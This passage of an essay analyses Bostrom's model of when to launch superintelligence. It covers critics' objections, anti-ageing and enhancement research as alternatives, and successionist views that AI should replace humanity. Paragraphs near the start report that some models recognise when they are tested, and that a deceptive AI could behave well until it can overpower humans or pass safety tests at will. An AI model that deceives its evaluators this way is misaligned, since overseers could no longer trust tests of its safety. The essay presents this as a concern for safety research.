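Nobody can launch AGI today, so Bostrom splits the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, then 5% and eventually 2%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is exactly the combined length of the two fast periods, when the risk falls by nearly half. The recommended pause therefore follows directly from the assumed schedule, and a different guess would change it.

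If people could also choose when AGI arrives, their best option in this scenario would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch at a risk of about 26%, compared with 20% if they had waited the five years, but they would avoid five years of deaths. If the starting risk is 80% or more, hurrying is no longer the better choice in this scenario. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should get to AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before releasing it.

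This advice relies on researchers learning a great deal from the finished system in a short time. They can do so if it behaves the same way under study as it will after release. But some current models already recognise when they are being tested, and Yudkowsky expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win against humans. If he is right, researchers may find the most capable system the hardest to learn from.

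The same difficulty affects Bostrom's model of safety testing. Researchers don't know the risk, and they run a test each time their work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Researchers therefore launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing. In the scenario just described, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 years after AGI arrives to 3.2 and cuts the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing always helps in the model because people can ignore useless information. But a real test that a deceptive system could pass at will might do harm by giving researchers false confidence.

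A pause also needs someone to carry it out. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he admits that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is a few months, shorter than most of the pauses he calculates.

He is warier of governments. A national moratorium that exempted the armed forces could push AI work into secret military projects, and a strict worldwide ban might never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. One reader objected that many of the dangers he lists, such as development continuing elsewhere, are failures to achieve a pause and so aren't arguments against a successful one. That is true, but anyone who campaigns for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one.

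### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date to launch AGI differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may not live through a ten-year wait, while a 20-year-old very probably will. A person whose life is miserable also has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from one. Although poor countries have younger populations, he says their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

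Bostrom also considers the opposite view, that someone who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. On that view, the young have the stronger claim, and the best date for superintelligence is much later. Bostrom answers that people undervalue long life because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites research on hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

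The argument from priority works only if the worst-off receive the new medicine. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that Bostrom always assumes everyone's life is extended, and asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would barely rise above 40, and no appreciable risk would be worth taking. That case is extreme, but the poor would face the full risk of extinction from the first day, and politics would determine how much of the benefit they received.

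### What the calculation takes for granted

Bostrom shows that a substantial risk of extinction is not enough by itself to rule out building superintelligence if only people now alive count and success would give them much longer lives. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a one-in-ten risk rules it out from every point of view. He does not show that AGI should be built soon, because that depends on the size of the risk and the speed of safety research, and he estimates neither.

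He also assumes that death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds. Elsewhere in the paper, he doubts that AI just short of AGI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. Superintelligence might shorten that process but would hardly eliminate it.

The model also overstates the harm of waiting by assuming a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, which means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the people alive. An average of 40 remaining years is about right, but most of the deaths come towards the end of those years, whereas the model gives people of all ages the same chance of dying each year.

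If the death rate in the worked example were 0.8% and stayed there, the same formula would give a wait of nearly twenty years instead of the 9.4 years Bostrom finds. The rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best wait lies somewhere between the two. His short waits therefore suit the old better than they suit the average person.

Finally, no outcome in the model is worse than death. One commenter worried about people who align a superintelligence to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Anyone who considers that a real possibility should accept less risk than the formulas allow.

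### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom had come close to the opposite conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which is about what humanity loses by developing technology late. He argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, for example, a ten-year delay would waste a hundred-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

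In 2013 Nick Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that claim literally as a guide to policy.

This choice makes a large difference in the later timing model. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so from an impersonal point of view the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a war or an engineered plague, destroys it first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from launching AGI still starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38, when the launch risk is below 1%. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that balances the two dangers in much the same way.

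Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, without counting each possible person equally. The reader who found the misprint tested a mild version of this attitude, in which people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait 8 months and expect to live 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and expect to live 1,008. The risk by then would be about 6%, compared with 19% after 8 months. The sacrifice lengthened every waiting time in the paper's table by at least four years.

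This result weakens the case for hurrying more than any of Bostrom's own variations does. Near the best date, life expectancy changes little from one year to the next, so by waiting, people can make humanity much safer while losing little of their own life expectancy.

In a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk, the economist Charles Jones imagined a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. At 1% a year, running it for forty years would carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. If a second car improves life much less than the first, further growth soon stops being worth the risk. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts far more risk, because people go on valuing extra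 years of life after they have lost interest in extra goods. The prospect of longer life, which matters most to transhumanists, is therefore a stronger reason to take the risk than the prospect of wealth.

Faster technological progress can also benefit future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, found that it may raise the danger in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Their result concerns speeding up all technology together. It gives much less support to speeding up AI ahead of everything else, including the research that might make it safe.

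Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the paper should never have been based on the person-affecting view. He compared doing so to planning for a sociopath who doesn't mind whom he kills as long as he survives. He added that if any earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that governments already come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste safely than on comforts for the present population, and they leave their debts to the next generation. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and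 colleagues in which people asked in the plainest terms did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

Habryka is right that the difference matters, since a little concern for the future changes the answer a lot in the 10% calculation. But calling the view sociopathic goes too far, because someone can hold it out of a desire to help people who are suffering now, while seeing no duty to create new people.

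Bostrom told Jan Kulveit, another critic on LessWrong, that he would not endorse the view all things considered. He thought it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different ethical theories share power according to how plausible they are. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but he has worked out only what one view implies and has not yet weighed it against the others.

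### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom writes about surgery on the whole human race without mentioning consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete prohibition, which he calls "a bit much". But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

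Bostrom does not seem to have answered Häggström directly. His closest reply was to Kulveit, who had made the similar point that the patient's wishes seemed to have no place in the analysis. Bostrom said that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient who then decides. He also expected processes far from ideal or legitimate to determine what happens.

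That answers the charge that the calculation is improper, but it doesn't show that an AI company would be justified in acting on the result. A heart patient's decision about surgery doesn't endanger anyone else's life, whereas a single AGI launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused to take the risk.

An accelerationist could reply that the dying have not consented to a ban either. This is a fair point, and a majority vote would not fully answer it, because the young and healthy could outvote the old and sick. But a ban leaves people with dangers they already face, while launching AGI exposes them to a new one. Anyone who thinks that difference matters will expect the builders, rather than the objectors, to get permission.

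Another LessWrong reader challenges the analogy more strongly with a thought experiment. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the reader imagines a procedure that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Under the simple formula, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Nearly everybody would find the procedure monstrous, even though it is better for humanity than that gamble in one respect, because the survivors could have children.

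Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was "acceptable". He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that the lottery leads to very unequal outcomes. His first point is correct and concedes a great deal, because it means that a higher life expectancy does not make a launch right. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance may excuse a bystander, but it does less to excuse the company that builds the machine.

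### Would people take the bet?

Häggström also doubts that people value long life as the model supposes. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He grants that an advocate could say people are confused about what they really want, but he considers imposing a huge risk on them for that reason unacceptably paternalistic.

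He offers no survey to support his guess, and people may answer a strange question differently after thinking it over. But Bostrom's evidence is weak as well. His measure of how much people dislike risk comes from studies of ordinary human lifespans, and he applies it to lives more than ten times longer than anyone has lived. Without discounting, this dislike of risk lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. For a person who saw no point in living more than another sixty years, the limit would be roughly 33%, as in the 60-year case.

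People also want things that a count of good years leaves out. Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. In the paper, Bostrom thought concern for family roughly cancelled out, since grandparents would favor waiting for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would favor hurrying for their grandparents'. He told Kulveit that AI might make the world easier to understand, and that the wish for the world to go on belonged in the analysis he had put off.

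The cancelling works only among people who are already alive. A woman who hopes to have grandchildren has a strong interest in humanity's survival, and there are no living grandchildren whose interest in haste would offset hers. Because she already exists, even someone who takes the person-affecting view could count her wish. Bostrom leaves it out because he measures the length and quality of people's own lives, and people care about more than that.

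Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as an argument for speed, even though its narrow assumptions give it almost no bearing on policy. Häggström complained that Bostrom could answer critics of his conclusions by saying he had only worked out where the person-affecting view leads. Bostrom warns in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy. But he writes, without repeating the conditions, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Bostrom called Kulveit's prediction plausible and said he had no talent for staying "on message".

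### If medicine gets there first

The surgery comparison assumes that no milder treatment will be available soon. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine could make the best launch date considerably later, even before anyone received it. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, most of those now alive could expect to live another fifty years. He says it might then make sense to wait that long for the risk to become minimal.

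He also calculates what happens if the death rate drops to 1/1,400 just as AGI becomes possible. If AGI is available immediately, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 for a starting risk of 80%. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the pause for the 80% risk reaches almost 34 years. People would still launch eventually, because they would not wait forever for the better life that superintelligence might bring.

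The paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One commenter noted that Bostrom works through eight scenarios of safety progress and several discount rates, but treats the most obvious alternative to AGI as a side case. The main tables in effect give it no chance. Others asked why he had left out cryonics, since people who expect to be revived later have less to lose by waiting.

Bostrom replied in the discussion that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timetable. He thought there was a fair chance that existing methods already preserve the brain well enough, but very few people sign up for them. More people would use longevity medicine, he said, and although it had advanced slowly so far, AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw that possibility as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.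 He gave no probabilities, so a 40-year-old cannot use his calculation to judge whether AGI or longevity medicine offers the better chance of a longer life.

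## Could ageing be cured, or people enhanced, without AGI?

In February 2026 David Wood put forward the hypothesis that "perceived hopelessness about aging materially increases tolerance for AI risk", and that believable progress against ageing would reduce that tolerance. Someone who expects a treatment in fifteen years has more reason to wait for AGI than someone who expects to die of old age. In Bostrom's model, too, a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer delay.

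Wood bases his hypothesis on often hearing people argue this way. He offers no survey, and he accepts that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the rush. The hypothesis may not fit the people who decide how fast AI develops very well. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page funded the ageing laboratory Calico in 2013, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, invested in the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences in 2022. Neither man had given up on biology, yet Google and OpenAI raced ahead with AI anyway. The hypothesis is more plausible for transhumanists who cheer such companies on.

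Wood also has an interest in the conclusion, because he is executive director of the foundation whose experiments he wants people to fund. He wants this funding in addition to AI regulation, alignment research and selective pauses.

### Repairing old mice

The Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation bases its work on a theory of its president, Aubrey de Grey, who regards ageing as damage that the body does to itself by staying alive. Many researchers try to slow the damage by adjusting the body's chemistry, which de Grey thinks is too complicated to adjust safely. He would rather let the damage happen and repair it from time to time, as a mechanic does with an old car. Since there are several kinds of damage and any of them can kill, he expects combinations of treatments to do far better than single ones.

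The foundation aims to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice treated at 18 months old, which would otherwise live to about 30 months on average. Both average and maximum lifespan must increase. Wood compares this to treating people at 50 so that they live to 110 on average instead of 80.

LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* gives the results of the first attempt. From early 2023, a laboratory in Syracuse, New York, worked with 1,000 mice, ten groups of each sex, and began treatment when they were about 19 months old. Different groups received none, some or all of these:

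- rapamycin, a drug that stops transplant patients from rejecting a new organ
- a drug meant to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but still harm the tissue around them
- a gene therapy for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes
- blood-forming stem cells from young mice

The last mouse died on 12 February 2025. Mice given all four treatments lived longer on average than untreated mice, but their maximum lifespan did not increase radically. De Grey called this a "qualified win" in his final update for the LEV Foundation (2025). He conceded that other researchers had been getting about the same gain for decades by restricting the animals' calories.

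The results in females don't fit his theory well. Rapamycin alone, the only one of the four treatments that adjusts the body's chemistry, did nearly as well as all four together. Females given only the other three kept up with the best groups for about a year, then died quickly until no more of them were left than in the untreated groups. The foundation infers that the repairs worked but wore off because a single round was not enough. That may be right, and the next study will test it. The results in males gave better support for combining treatments, since all four together beat rapamycin alone for most of the study. The drug against senescent cells had no significant effect by itself, probably because it broke down in the gut. *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work*, published on the longevity site Fight Aging!, presents the study as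 a warning against mixing treatments without a good reason for each.

Doubling the last 12 months of a mouse's 30-month life would make its whole life 40% longer. Most single treatments achieve much less. *Blocking One Enzyme Extended Lifespan in Aging Mice by 17%* (Nield, 2026) describes a typical good result. Inc. Russia reports that the company Longevica tested 1,033 compounds on more than 16,000 mice over four years, and that the best five lengthened life by 16–22%, though Longevica has not released the data. Rapamycin has the strongest record. At least twelve independent groups have tested it in mice, in addition to the American government's programme, and a 2026 review, *Bench to bedside*, calls it the most reproducible anti-ageing compound ever studied.

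One published result would already meet the foundation's target. *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions*, a 2024 review, lists a telomerase gene therapy that lengthened the median lifespan of mice by 41% and the maximum by 42% when treatment began at 18 months. But later studies in this field often find smaller effects. The review also lists a 17% gain from the plant compound fisetin, but the government programme could not reproduce it. Some of the foundation's own four treatments also did less than it had expected from earlier publications.

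In the second study, the foundation plans to test eight treatments, in 20 combinations, on 2,000 mice. Mice will receive some of the repairs repeatedly. The new treatments include an antibody-style blocker of an inflammatory signal, fats that resist chemical damage, and partial reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that make cells behave as if they were younger. All treated mice will also receive rapamycin and a running wheel, so any further gain will have to come from something else. Some groups will receive one treatment, some seven, and some all eight. If mice live longer when one treatment is left out, that treatment is interfering with the others.

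The study is short of money and behind schedule. The foundation's page on the design, also called *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, scheduled it to start in the second half of 2025. That December, LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* (2025) moved the main phase to about the middle of 2026, with significant results expected in 2028. But in June 2026, LEV Foundation's *RMR2 searching for synergies in rejuvenation biotechnology*, an appeal for funds, described the study as only now entering its pilot phase. The appeal lists $630,000 in donations, about an eighth of the $5 million the foundation thinks it needs. Of this, $110,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is better known for supporting work on existential risk.

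Wood thinks success is more likely to come from a third study, finished by the end of 2030. In his scenario, affordable treatments take at least 5 years off the biological age of people over 60 by 2035, and at least 10 years by 2040. He stresses that nobody can predict the dates. The scenario is more ambitious than it looks, because it implies that treated people would not age between 2035 and 2040. A woman of 60 in 2035 would have the body of a 55-year-old, and she would still have it in 2040, at 65.

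Steele (2026) estimates in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that life expectancy currently rises by a couple of months per calendar year. Longevity escape velocity requires a rise of more than twelve months per year, so medicine would have to improve about six times as fast.

### Treatments in people, and what AI has added

Partial reprogramming has now been tried in humans. In April 2026, according to National Geographic, an ophthalmologist in California injected ER-100, a treatment developed by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, into the eye of a man with glaucoma. The treatment carries three genes normally active in embryos. An antibiotic switches them on for eight weeks, and they are meant to return damaged nerve cells to a younger state without turning them into another kind of cell.

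In October Life Biosciences (2026), which is running the trial, reported on its first three glaucoma patients. None had a serious adverse event in the first 56 days, and two could see better in parts of their visual field. These are early results from a trial without a control group, and scores on such eye tests vary from one visit to the next. The trial, which tests whether the treatment is safe, will include 12 glaucoma patients and may last five years. Sinclair chose the eye because it is a closed space where less can go wrong. Rejuvenating a whole body would be much riskier, since cells that are rejuvenated too far can become cancerous.

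AI had little to do with inventing ER-100, but it may improve the next generation of such treatments. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes how a small language model redesigned the proteins used in reprogramming. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins raised markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones. That is a large improvement in one step of a long process, but it does not yet show whether animals would live longer.

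The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to find the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) says that getting from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug took about 18 months. A 12-week trial then found signs that the drug improved patients' lungs.

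In September 2026 the company published a second analysis of that trial using "ageing clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age, in this case from proteins in the blood. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* notes that 42 of the trial's 71 patients had agreed to the tests. All six clocks gave younger readings for patients on the drug. According to Qazinform's *AI-designed drug may slow signs of human aging*, the dose that helped the lungs most was not the one that changed the clock readings most, which is some evidence that the drug does more than treat the disease. But the overall effect was strongest after four weeks and had weakened by the twelfth, and everyone in the trial was ill. The cardiologist Eric Topol said in Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows* that "we do not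 yet have a definitive trial".

Machine learning might help most by shortening experiments, because researchers studying lifespan normally have to wait for the animals to die. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave male mice either one of four drugs known to lengthen life or less food, and measured small molecules in seven tissues eight months later. A machine-learning program could tell treated mice from untreated ones before any difference in survival appeared. If a similar test worked in people, companies could drop useless treatments within months.

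AI has produced a promising drug, better proteins and a possible early test, but nobody has yet shown that any of them lengthens a human life. Wood thinks a cleverer AI would not solve the main problem, a lack of data on treatments given together. He points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on structures that scientists had been collecting since 1971. This argument also weakens the case for AGI, because a superintelligence would have to learn from the same slow experiments on mice. But it could design better experiments and run more of them, and Wood doesn't show that this would make little difference.

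### Raising human intelligence

Yudkowsky hopes for people clever enough to solve alignment. He would rather make people smarter than make machines smart, because people start out friendly. A brilliant child usually develops concern for others while growing up, but engineers have to find a way to train it into a neural network.

The method closest to use is embryo selection. A couple having IVF (fertilisation outside the body) gets several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a program predicts which would grow into the most intelligent adult. Each of thousands of genetic variants has a tiny effect, so the program adds them up. The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the program predicts:

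gain = (expected lead of the best of n embryos, in standard deviations) × (spread of predicted scores among the embryos)

The best of ten embryos scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed a nearly ideal predictor with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictors available in 2019. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect was offering customers a gain of more than six points.

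A few IQ points per child won't produce the researchers Yudkowsky wants. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which a laboratory grows eggs and sperm from the best embryo's cells, makes new embryos from them, and selects again. Five rounds might add 65 points, if the gains kept accumulating that far outside the normal range. Biologists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but laboratory-grown human eggs are not ready for use. Even if they were ready in 2027, the first children would not be experienced scientists until the 2050s.

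Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Yudkowsky has raised the idea, though he admits it probably won't work. Gene editing has become more capable. Steele describes a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose doctors designed a gene therapy just for him, and a treatment that cuts cholesterol by switching off a single gene. But both treatments change only one gene, and they act on the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain. Raising intelligence noticeably would take hundreds of changes in billions of brain cells, and many of the relevant genes may act mostly before birth.

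Bostrom's warning that intelligent people can be wicked applies to enhanced people too. But an enhanced human would still have one body, need sleep, and depend on others for food. A wicked one could do great harm but could not overpower everyone else, and many others of similar ability could oppose him.

### Copying a brain

Anders Sandberg has worked for many years on whole brain emulation, or uploading. In 2008 he and Bostrom published a roadmap for it. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and connection, and a computer would then run a model of the network. If the model were accurate enough, it should think and remember as the person did.

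The emulation wouldn't age, and it would start with a human being's values, so nobody would have to specify them. Transhumanists disagree about whether it would be the person who was scanned, which matters a good deal because the scanning destroys the brain.

Brain mapping has advanced, but it is still very far from human scale. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons. In 2024, an international team published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion. If the size of the largest mapped brain kept growing at the average rate of those 38 years, it would reach human size in about 80 more years. AI now does much of the tracing, so progress may be much faster.

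A wiring diagram is also not enough to emulate a brain, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. After four decades, nobody has a complete working emulation of the worm. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^18 operations a second, which today's largest supercomputers can manage, and ten million times as many, depending on how much biological detail matters.

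Emulation has two drawbacks for anyone worried about AGI. First, researchers who learned how the brain works might use the knowledge to build brain-like AI long before they could copy a person. Second, a large emulation would need the same computers that a treaty against AGI would restrict, so inspectors would have to find out whether a data centre was running an emulation or training an AI.

### Merging with the machines

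Natasha Vita-More and Elon Musk favour a closer union of people and AI, while Yudkowsky rejects the idea. Musk co-founded the company Neuralink in 2016 and has argued that people need a fast connection between brain and computer to keep up with AI.

Existing brain implants are medical devices. Neuralink's has about a thousand electrodes on fine threads in the part of the brain that controls movement. It detects which movement a paralysed person is trying to make and moves a cursor accordingly. The first patient received one in January 2024 and could soon play chess on a computer, although most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks. Twelve people had one by September 2025. Other research groups reported implants in 2023 that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. That is a great help to someone who can't speak, but healthy people talk at about 160 words a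 minute.

A faster connection between brain and computer might not help healthy people much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that human thought and action, from typing to playing video games, run at only about 10 bits a second. If they are right, the bottleneck is in the brain, and a person with a perfect implant would control a computer only slightly faster than a person with a keyboard.

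The more serious difficulty is that a person merged with a superintelligence would have nothing to contribute. This happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the human had nothing to add. The merged person would be safe only if the machine half already cared about the human half, so merging needs a solution to alignment and can't replace one. With AI short of AGI, implants could still improve memory or concentration, as transhumanists have long wanted. But if people had to accept an implant to keep up, they would lose the right to refuse enhancement that Vita-More's own manifesto defends.

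### Are the alternatives too slow?

An accelerationist can accept all this and reply that AI will arrive first. If Amodei is right that AI will match Nobel laureates by 2027, only treatments now in trials could come sooner, and none of those is a cure for ageing. If Toby Ord is right that AGI could easily be more than ten years away, Wood's first treatments might arrive before it, but enhanced scientists and uploaded brains almost certainly wouldn't.

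Supporters of a halt reply that the race is a choice, and that stopping AGI would give the slower methods time. The strength of this reply depends on the method. A halt until 2040, such as the AI Futures Project proposes, could be long enough for ageing research, since it would cover Wood's whole scenario. But children conceived through embryo selection next year would be only twelve by then. The halt would have to last until the 2050s for them to grow up and do research, and a treaty gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because AI keeps needing fewer chips. Max More's objection about policing therefore applies most strongly to the long halt that Yudkowsky's preferred alternative needs.

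A halt might also slow the alternatives down. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and Demis Hassabis thinks disease might end within about a decade. Both men sell AI, but if they are partly right, a halt would delay medical progress by years. The length of the delay would depend on which AI work the halt covered. The model OpenAI used to redesign proteins was a small version of GPT-4o, a general chatbot, so a ban on all general-purpose models would have prevented that work. Wood's version would have allowed it, because it freezes only the push towards superintelligence and keeps existing AI in use.

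As in Bostrom's model, the old have the most to lose by waiting. The average person alive is about 30, according to Steele, and could live to see several generations of treatment even if Wood's forecast is wrong by decades. A man of 75 would be 84 when Wood's first therapies appeared in 2035, if he lived that long and they appeared on time. Except for cryonics, the alternatives offer him little hope, and Wood's argument gives him hardly any reason to stop wanting AGI soon.

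## Would it matter if machines replaced us?

An old man who wants AGI for its medicine has to survive its arrival to benefit. Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, can want AGI even if nobody survives. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier as saying that few people believe this but that they hold very influential positions. Proof that AGI would kill everyone might not persuade successionists to stop.

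### From "mind children" to "worthy successors"

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed a theory that the first things to reproduce were clay crystals, and that DNA at first helped them and later replaced them. He thought human culture was about to replace human genes in the same way. Knowledge already passes between people without changing their DNA, and once machines could use that knowledge to build better machines, they would no longer need people. Moravec expected the machines to work for humanity for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes, as children do, while their aged parents "silently fade away".

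Moravec was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as humanity's heirs. He also imagined a way for people to join them, in which a robot surgeon would copy a patient's brain into a computer one thin layer at a time while the patient stayed awake.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected much more trouble. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a godlike machine. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008 that condenses his 2005 book, predicted that humanity would split into three camps:

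- Cosmists want to build artilects. They find human concerns petty in a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and building a higher being would be a kind of religion for them.
- Terrans want to prevent it, because artilects might come to see humans as pests.
- Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

De Garis estimated that a human brain processes about 10^16 bits a second, from 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection. A machine the size of an asteroid that stored one bit on every atom could process 10^52 bits a second, 10^36 times as many. He expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but they didn't. He also granted that speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. But Cosmists and Terrans would disagree in much the same way about machines only a thousand times more capable than people.

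De Garis thought the quarrel would end in a war that kills billions. The Terrans would have to strike before the artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose, and the Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. He extrapolated the death toll from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) and the two world wars (about 20 million and 50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His reasoning about the first strike is better, because anyone who believes that AGI will kill everyone, and that nobody will be able to stop it once it exists, has a reason to use force early. Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres follows the same logic, though he wants governments to enforce a treaty, while de Garis's Terrans want to exterminate their opponents.

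Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly took the Cosmist side at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, recalls Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. One guest's recollection is weak evidence of what Page believes now.

Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, has made the case publicly. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons why AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity:

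1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because a ban on superintelligence doesn't require countries to agree on how to run the world. In 1987, countries that agreed about little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The conclusion also doesn't show that succession would be good. Death from ageing has always seemed inevitable, but transhumanists have never accepted that as a reason to welcome it.

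Sutton welcomes succession. He told Patel that the universe went from dust to stars, planets and life, and that designed beings are the next great stage. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing, and says he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, recommends meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

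By September 2025, Dan Faggella had organised an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) defines a worthy successor as an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. According to Vox, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

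### Three hopes that people confuse

Talk of "mind children" and "merging" blurs three different hopes, which have very different consequences for a person who wants to stay human:

| Hope | What happens to someone who wants to stay human | Who comes closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces humanity | Dies, or has no part in the future | Sutton, Faggella, the Cosmists |
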